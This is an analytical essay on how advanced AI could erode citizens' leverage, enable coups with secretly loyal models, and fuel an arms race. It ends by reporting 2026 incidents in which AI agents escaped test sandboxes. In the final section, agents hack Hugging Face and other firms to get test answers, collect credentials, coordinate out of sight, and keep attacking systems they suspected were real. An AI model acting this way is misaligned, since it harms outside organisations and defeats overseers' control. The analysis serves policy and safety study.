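Some writers exaggerate how badly oil states treat people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. In 1971, 159 of every 1,000 children born in Oman died young, and by 2010 only 9 did. Equatorial Guinea earned about as much per person from natural resources, and each country was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on, but child deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000.

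The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Most Gulf monarchs, including Oman's, faced credible threats of revolt and built welfare states to prevent it. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that such a threat would help people under advanced AI, because surveillance and drones could make an uprising hopeless.

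After five decades of research, scholars still dispute whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews dozens of studies and concludes that oil helps autocracies survive. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect on democracy. The effect seems to date from the late 1970s, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to keep the profits. Ross finds the evidence on existing democracies much less clear. Some studies report that oil stabilises them, while others find no effect, or find harm only in poorer countries.

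The proposed mechanism is that people who pay taxes watch how their government spends the money. In a field experiment in Blora, a district of Indonesia, citizens monitored officials more when the researcher emphasised taxation, but not when she emphasised a windfall. Comparisons between countries give weaker support, partly because governments hide what they earn from oil. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* uses better data on government revenue and also finds support for a resource curse.

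The economist Stephen Haber and the political scientist Victor Menaldo traced countries' histories back to 1800 and found that the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or even reversed. Ross and a colleague replied that the link returns in the same data after allowing for a change after 1980. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner think any curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia. Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf monarchies distort the statistics through survivorship bias, and they find no curse after correcting for it. In some regions oil may even have helped new democracies last. Companies recently found huge amounts of oil in Guyana, but in *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll see ordinary "politics with resources" there, not the transformation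 the theory predicts.

The narrower claim that oil wealth stabilises autocracies has held up better. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) finds substantial evidence for it, but no consensus on the curse as a whole. Perhaps the most useful evidence comes from countries where oil production declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak year of production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That figure alone could reflect a worldwide trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had also risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests and electoral competition increased. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about saying that the decline in oil caused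 these changes, since something else could have happened at the same time.

If their explanation is right, it is a reason to worry about AI. Autocrats who run short of oil need their people again, but income from AI might not run out. AI would also replace more of what people supply, because it could do the work of the soldiers and clerks that a government with oil money still has to hire.

The comparison is less helpful for established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, find that the effect of a discovery differs from country to country. Drago and Laine, citing the same research, report that countries that were already quite democratic escaped the damage. Norway, the usual example, had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

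Most of these writers pass over another difference between oil and AI. A government can take the profits from oil that lies under its own country. If an accountant in Portugal loses her job to a system that runs in an American data centre, Portugal loses her taxes and may collect very little from the company that replaced her. Many governments could therefore end up without revenue from either workers or AI, and would depend on a few foreign companies or states.

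### Jobs and adoption in 2026

Governments still need their workers. AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but its use and effect in business are still limited. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that a quarter of American businesses use AI, although the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16 per cent of American employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

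The evidence on employment is mixed, and the effects found so far are mostly on young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026). In France, employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen (Banque de France, *Generative AI*, 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

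The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every weak job market. But a gap that begins with the youngest workers is what one would expect if firms kept their experienced staff and stopped training replacements. If that continued, the loss of human skills that Kulveit and colleagues predict would appear only as older workers retired.

Labour's share of income has moved further. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable for over a century, but a narrower official measure, which covers American businesses outside farming, has fallen. It averaged about 64 per cent from 1947 to 2000 and was about 54 per cent by late 2025, its lowest on record. Most of that fall came before chatbots were available, so it can't be evidence that AI is displacing workers, but it does suggest that a large decline can happen without much political response.

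These figures don't rule out a later collapse, since wages in Kulveit and colleagues' model also look healthy until shortly before they fall. But the figures do show that the process, if it has begun, is at an early stage, when strikes and elections still work.

### Would people let it happen?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity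 and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming a rival species.

Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but it is consistent with a prediction of gradual change. Factories did switch from steam to electric motors, though it took decades. A better reason for hope is that people who can hold up a process have some power over it. As long as a drug needs a doctor's trial and a regulator's signature, the company has to satisfy those people. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that the benefits of AI arrive sooner, and faster drug testing would save lives. But some of the delays they would remove also give people a chance to refuse.

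In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. They may be right, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on one. A government that ran on ten thousand loyal officials instead of a million ordinary ones would still have far less to fear from the public.

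Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for including no real opposition to the predicted decline. All its feedback loops make things worse, whereas people in the past have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and changed their course. Expectations alone can make a sound bank fail, if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Likewise, Jedlička thinks that the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, and calls this a "social singularity".

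This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the decline as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the decline and stop it. They answer that pressure in one area spills into the others, which explains why resistance would be difficult but not why it would fail. Whether resistance succeeds depends on timing. In the invented budget, strikes lose their force as the decline proceeds, so people who waited until they were poor would act too late. The conflict that Jedlička expects could also go badly, as in de Garis's forecast of war.

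AI could also help people defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with the AI systems on the other side. A tenant could have a good lawyer for almost nothing, and a voter could ask what a 900-page bill would do to her pension. This would be a real gain, especially in the next few years. But governments and large companies could afford more and better systems, and even a skilled advocate needs something to bargain with. Good advice to each person also wouldn't solve the collective problem, because a faithful adviser would tell a factory owner to automate before the competition did.

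The simplest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that citizens can vote whether or not they are useful to the state. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Adults who lost their jobs to AI would still outnumber the owners of AI companies, and could vote to tax the companies or take a share of them.

Pensioners keep political influence without working partly because everyone else hopes to become one. Their votes also count because officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election. If machines did those jobs, whoever controlled the machines could decide whether to respect the result. The comparison with pensioners therefore applies best to a country that automates its offices and factories but keeps people in its courts and army.

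Owning part of the AI economy would help, but it might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. *Position* recommends a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make governments rely on AI companies for revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. The law would therefore have to direct the money to citizens in a way that later governments could not easily undo.

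Alaska has done something like this since 1982, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. The dividend is very popular, but in 2016, when low oil prices had left the state with a budget deficit, the governor cut it by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans could still vote, and the governor did not win another term, but they had no legal claim to the missing money. It would have been harder for the state to take shares that residents held in their own names.

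## One state or company in control: races, coups and the end of checks and balances

Checks and balances work because rulers need other people, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Someone who commanded a superintelligence might not need anyone else, so political order could fall even if the machine obeyed its owner perfectly.

Suppose a defence research agency builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project refuses to give it up. The president sends troops to seize the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats them. The legislature passes a law transferring control, but the project ignores it, and the courts can't enforce their orders without troops. Elections might continue, but only if the head of the project allowed them, so citizens would be dominated in Pettit's sense by a person instead of a machine. It would make little difference whether the agency belonged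 to a democracy or a dictatorship.

The example assumes that the machine could beat an army, which it probably couldn't do early on. A data centre needs a lot of electricity, and a few soldiers can cut a power line. The machine would need weapons, people willing to fight for it, or copies in places the army couldn't reach. A project head who wanted to seize power would do better to wait until the government had put the machine in charge of its drones, communications and intelligence.

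### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that whoever gained a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a tyranny or a machine that ruled alone. It would have no rivals, so nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

Whether one project could get so far ahead depends on how long its lead is and how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's system is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the runner-up's. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 4 times if every three months, and 64 times if every month. Bostrom therefore expects a single winner if machines go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, and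 several competitors if it takes decades. For speeds in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) traces the idea of a singleton partly to the assumption that an intelligence explosion would produce at least one agent far superior to human civilisation. "At least one" allows for rivals, so the explosion alone would not necessarily produce a singleton.

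The leader would also have to choose to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks human organisations hold back partly because they fear failure and can't fully trust their own members, and that these concerns would restrain a machine less. People who controlled an obedient machine might still have scruples, but they would need far fewer others to agree.

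### Coups with fewer accomplices

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, legislators climbed fences to get in, and within three hours 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. A coup usually needs hundreds or thousands of people to follow orders, and any of them may hesitate.

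Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They consider three groups who might try to seize power: heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. AI could help them in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Robots at the National Assembly would not have hesitated.
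- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If armies and ministries then adopted the model, they would be installing the plotter's agents themselves. A model that helped to build its successors could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best system to themselves and set a huge number of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else had only weaker ones.

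Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access call for different remedies. Laws and contracts could deal with open loyalty by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, though a well-hidden one might be very hard to find. Exclusive access would end if several independent bodies, such as the legislature and the courts, had AI systems as good as the executive's.

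A plotter would also be taking a risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf, and couldn't easily use other people to control it in the meantime. The AI might keep the power for itself, which should worry potential plotters but does little to reassure everyone else.

One safeguard is a superintelligence that would refuse to take part in a coup. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, compare this to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and say that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. But if its operators can retrain it, they can train the refusal out. If they can't retrain it, nobody can correct a mistake in how it understands democracy, and it might defend today's institutions against later generations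 who want to improve them. The only way to avoid both problems is to make sure that no person or office can retrain it alone.

### Three risks of a race

The usual reason for letting a small group build superintelligence quickly and in secret is that a rival country might build it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would be dangerous in three ways.

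The simplest is that the United States could lose, since at most one side can win.

A race could also lead to war. Military AI would speed up fighting and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that partly automated retaliation. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two countries could each believe they would win. One might also have secretly hacked the other's forces. If one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen soon, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly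 under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

The third risk, which earlier arms races did not involve, is that people lose control of the machines. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes the two countries less willing to share it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The least cautious project may also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten projects each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40 per cent.

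Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. By contrast, a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. If Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of a race could start one.

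Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to do nothing in the meantime, and then either accept American terms or be weak enough to be disarmed. They add that an American monopoly could also produce an American dictator.

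### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence by accepting two assumptions behind the case for it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments know about this advantage and care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, a racing state faces three dangers, one after another.

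The first is attack. If China believes that an American superintelligence would leave it at America's mercy, it has good reason to strike the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited raid on data centres. Only three things could prevent this. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States has nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but that would be extremely difficult because the data centres are so large. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the United States doesn't have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted it to use for safety work.

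If the project survives, it may lose control of its machine. The case for racing assumes that a sudden leap in capability will produce a machine that can defeat every army. If that is true, losing control would be more harmful because of the machine's power, and more likely because the project would have less time to learn how to control it.

If a superintelligence stays under human control, the few people who command it have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Racing to build it makes this worse because a race requires speed and secrecy, which prevent public oversight. Even a country that races to protect democracy from China could lose its own democracy to the people who command the system.

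A state that had a 70 per cent chance of getting past each danger would have about a one in three chance of getting past all of them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that nobody raced. They model this as a trust dilemma, with payoffs like these (the American one first):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
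| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing makes sense here only for a country that expects the other to race, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, if it races. It should therefore hold back if *p* is at least one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

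The result depends on the 2 in the table, the value of racing alone. A government that was confident of controlling its machine and wanted to dominate others might put it at 12. It would then race even if it were certain that China would not, and if China assigned it a similar value, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states want only security. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

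Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development, because it would need the largest data centres. The two are harder to tell apart in 2026, because companies pursue superintelligence by improving the same models they sell to customers. Katzke and Futerman warn that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder.

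### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

The case for racing and the Manhattan trap both assume that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a state destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, because it depended on size, strength and skill. He says a confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about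 the outcome.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one that the enemy launched. Suppose the enemy has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single survivor could destroy a city. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its odds. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys, moving submarines into lakes or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. A general could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no machine could predict the choice without seeing the coin.

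A cyberattack might disable many weapons at once, so their chances of surviving would not be independent. Fearon replies that states can cut their nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and that an attack on communications would have only a temporary effect. He concedes that a machine capable of mind control could defeat all these measures, but considers the idea fanciful.

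Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. They suggest that we may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That could be true, but the same argument would support almost any prediction about superintelligence, whereas Fearon names particular obstacles and explains why they are hard to overcome. His case is weaker on timing, because states need years to build submarines and redesign control systems, and they might not start until the danger was obvious.

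If Fearon is right, there is much less reason to race or to attack someone who does. But this would only restrain leaders if they believed him. Rendall and colleagues note that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a country quick to attack in a crisis.

Nuclear weapons also protect states from one another, but they don't protect citizens from their own rulers. North Korea's bombs, for example, keep the Kim family safe from invasion but don't protect ordinary North Koreans from the family's rule. Superintelligence could therefore end checks and balances inside each country that had it, even if deterrence between countries survived. That would produce several entrenched governments instead of a singleton.

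### Stealing the lead

Espionage is another reason to doubt that one country could stay far ahead. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. An AI model is easier to steal than a bomb because it is a set of files. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) for the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leading country, because rivals that can steal its work will keep up, while rivals that can't will have more reason to attack.

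Stealing models would not necessarily close the gap, though. A country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model. If capability doubled every month and thieves got each model three months after it was finished, their newest model would be only an eighth as capable as the leader's. Spying would erase a lead when progress was slow but would do less when progress was fast, which is also when a lead would be most dangerous. It would also give powerful models to people who might not have stolen the safety research as well.

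### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could restrain each other without much trust. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of a company that supplies data for training AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which gives every state a reason not to try. Rivals might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They would have the same reason to act whether they feared that the state would succeed or that it would lose control of its AI.

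Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already roughly describes the situation between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to say clearly which steps would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, when the only evidence is that a rival's models are improving. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to strike, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. The threat may not be believable either, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland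 without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

An agreed rule would make such threats less dangerous. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat to enforce clear safety standards that a country has violated. Inspectors could track advanced chips, which only a few firms can make, and ask each country to account for how it uses them. Each chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a large amount of unexplained computing power would be a warning sign. Even then, deterrence would apply only between states, and foreign rivals would have little reason to intervene if a government used well-behaved AI to get rid of its own opposition.

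### Countries that can't win the race

Most countries couldn't win such a race or stop it alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins. The bet pays off only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the smaller country would have no recourse if its patron ignored its sovereignty. The Tlaxcalans made a similar bet when they allied with Cortés. He won, but their special status lasted only as long as Spain chose to respect it.

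Alliances look better while both sides still have something to offer. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued partner of the United States and "not a vassal state", because it supplied money, energy and sites for data centres in exchange for access to American AI. Those contributions are worth most while the United States is still building its AI capacity. Some countries try to develop their own, but *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, questions whether such independence is more than a "pipe dream" for them, because advanced models are so expensive.

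Countries that make things the superpowers can't easily replace may have the best bargaining position. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* recommends that middle powers build up such physical industries, and that those able to retaliate with nuclear weapons keep that ability. It also suggests putting American data centres where they would be easy to attack, so that the United States would have more reason to keep its promises. Countries would have to secure those promises early, because a superintelligence might eventually design replacements for everything they sell.

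### Constitutions for AI companies

Republican thinkers have long tried to protect people by dividing power and limiting it. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on Deudney and Singh's work on bounding power, doubt that this tradition could cope with superintelligence, because any limits seem too weak for power that great. The best remaining outcome might be an enlightened despot, which republics exist to prevent. If nobody can limit such power once it exists, people would have to limit it beforehand by controlling who may build superintelligence and on what terms.

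One possibility is to spread AI widely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China in advanced technology but not in centralisation, because authoritarian governments will always be better at centralising. It therefore favours many independent centres of AI. This would help only if no new system could overpower all the existing ones together, which again requires fairly slow progress. Spreading AI also helps terrorists. Fearon expects easier access to biological and chemical weapons to be one of AI's most serious effects on security, and the Bulletin article accepts that nobody should give strangers AI that could help them make a pathogen.

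The other possibility is to divide power inside the companies that build AI. OpenAI's founders discussed the danger in 2017, when Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk it was a bad idea to create a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Andy Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, applies the history of constitutions to the problem. Hall, a political economist at Stanford who also advises Meta, a competitor of the companies he discusses, draws three lessons:

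- **Divide power.** The Greek historian Polybius thought Rome was stable because consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each block the others.
- **Make breaking the rules costly.** After 1688, English kings needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans, and a king who defied it risked losing both his income and his throne.
- **Build institutions that outlast their founders.** Frederick the Great of Prussia abolished torture and tolerated religious minorities, but nothing bound his successors to his values.

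Hall applies these lessons to the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall admires the document but says it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it. He sees the same defect in OpenAI's and Google's equivalents. His criticism is fair about who governs the company. But the document also addresses something that Hall's lessons leave out. A model that refused to help with a coup would provide some of the resistance that plotters now meet from soldiers and clerks. That refusal would be more dependable if Anthropic couldn't remove it on its own.

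As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI. It would have a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations, and it could delay a model's release by 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. A company worried about falling behind could promise to accept such a board once its competitors did the same.

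English kings kept the bargain because they needed Parliament's money, and a similar arrangement could work while AI companies still need investors, chips, electricity and skilled staff. The people who provide these could back up a board, but only until the company's machines could earn the money and do the work themselves, which is why Hall wants the rules in place early. His proposal also has a gap, because someone planning a coup through exclusive access would never release the model. To stop that, the board would also need the power to suspend a system's use inside the company.

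## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026, and the regulators' response

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The incidents are the best evidence so far on step 4 of the argument, the claim that humans could not correct a dangerous system afterwards.

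### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, without the safeguards it includes in the versions customers use. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

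OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and took it down, but the managers who dealt with the outage didn't know how much the earlier events mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing. The company's timeline dates the rebuilt service to 8 July, and by the end of that day the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

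Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. The agents also got into accounts on four other services and, on 19 July, gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team received an alert that day, began stopping the tests, and connected the two events the next day. OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July and called the incident unprecedented. It later said it had encrypted the model responsible and restricted access to it.

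The agents had a modest goal, which was to get credit for tasks on a test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some had read the published description of the test and concluded that an answer would count only if they had reached it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had reached an answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

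Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, although the final goal was only to pass an exam. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Other agents read the messages, recognised an attack on real systems and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

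### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside testing firm's set-up had left the connection open, and Claude got out without forcing its way. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

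In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it broke into | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | No. It broke in after failing to abort its task |
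| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as its fictional target; it took user data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, after 15 outside systems had installed its harmful code | No. It kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | A company unconnected with the exercise | Yes, once it decided that the target was real |

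In July Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because Claude had seemed to believe what it was told, but it withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been through the exercise. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

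The one model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. They always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, which was true, so the figures may not predict what they would do on real systems.

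More cases came out over the summer. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI's models had also affected a software library in May, and according to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that the company failed to file the report European law required.

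### What the European Commission can do

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most advanced models must identify and limit serious dangers, including loss of control, as Soares explains. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can demand documents, get access to models and evaluate them. The Next Web reported that the office's enforcement unit had 36 people.

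The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the limit for the largest developers is 3 per cent.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can take a model off the market. Soares lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures it can request. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models and can at most impose fines. Both are partly right, because the Act lets the Commission request a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses, but the company itself has to carry out the withdrawal. A withdrawal also would not have affected the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because that model was never on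 sale.

By early September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. In October it pressed OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

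On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

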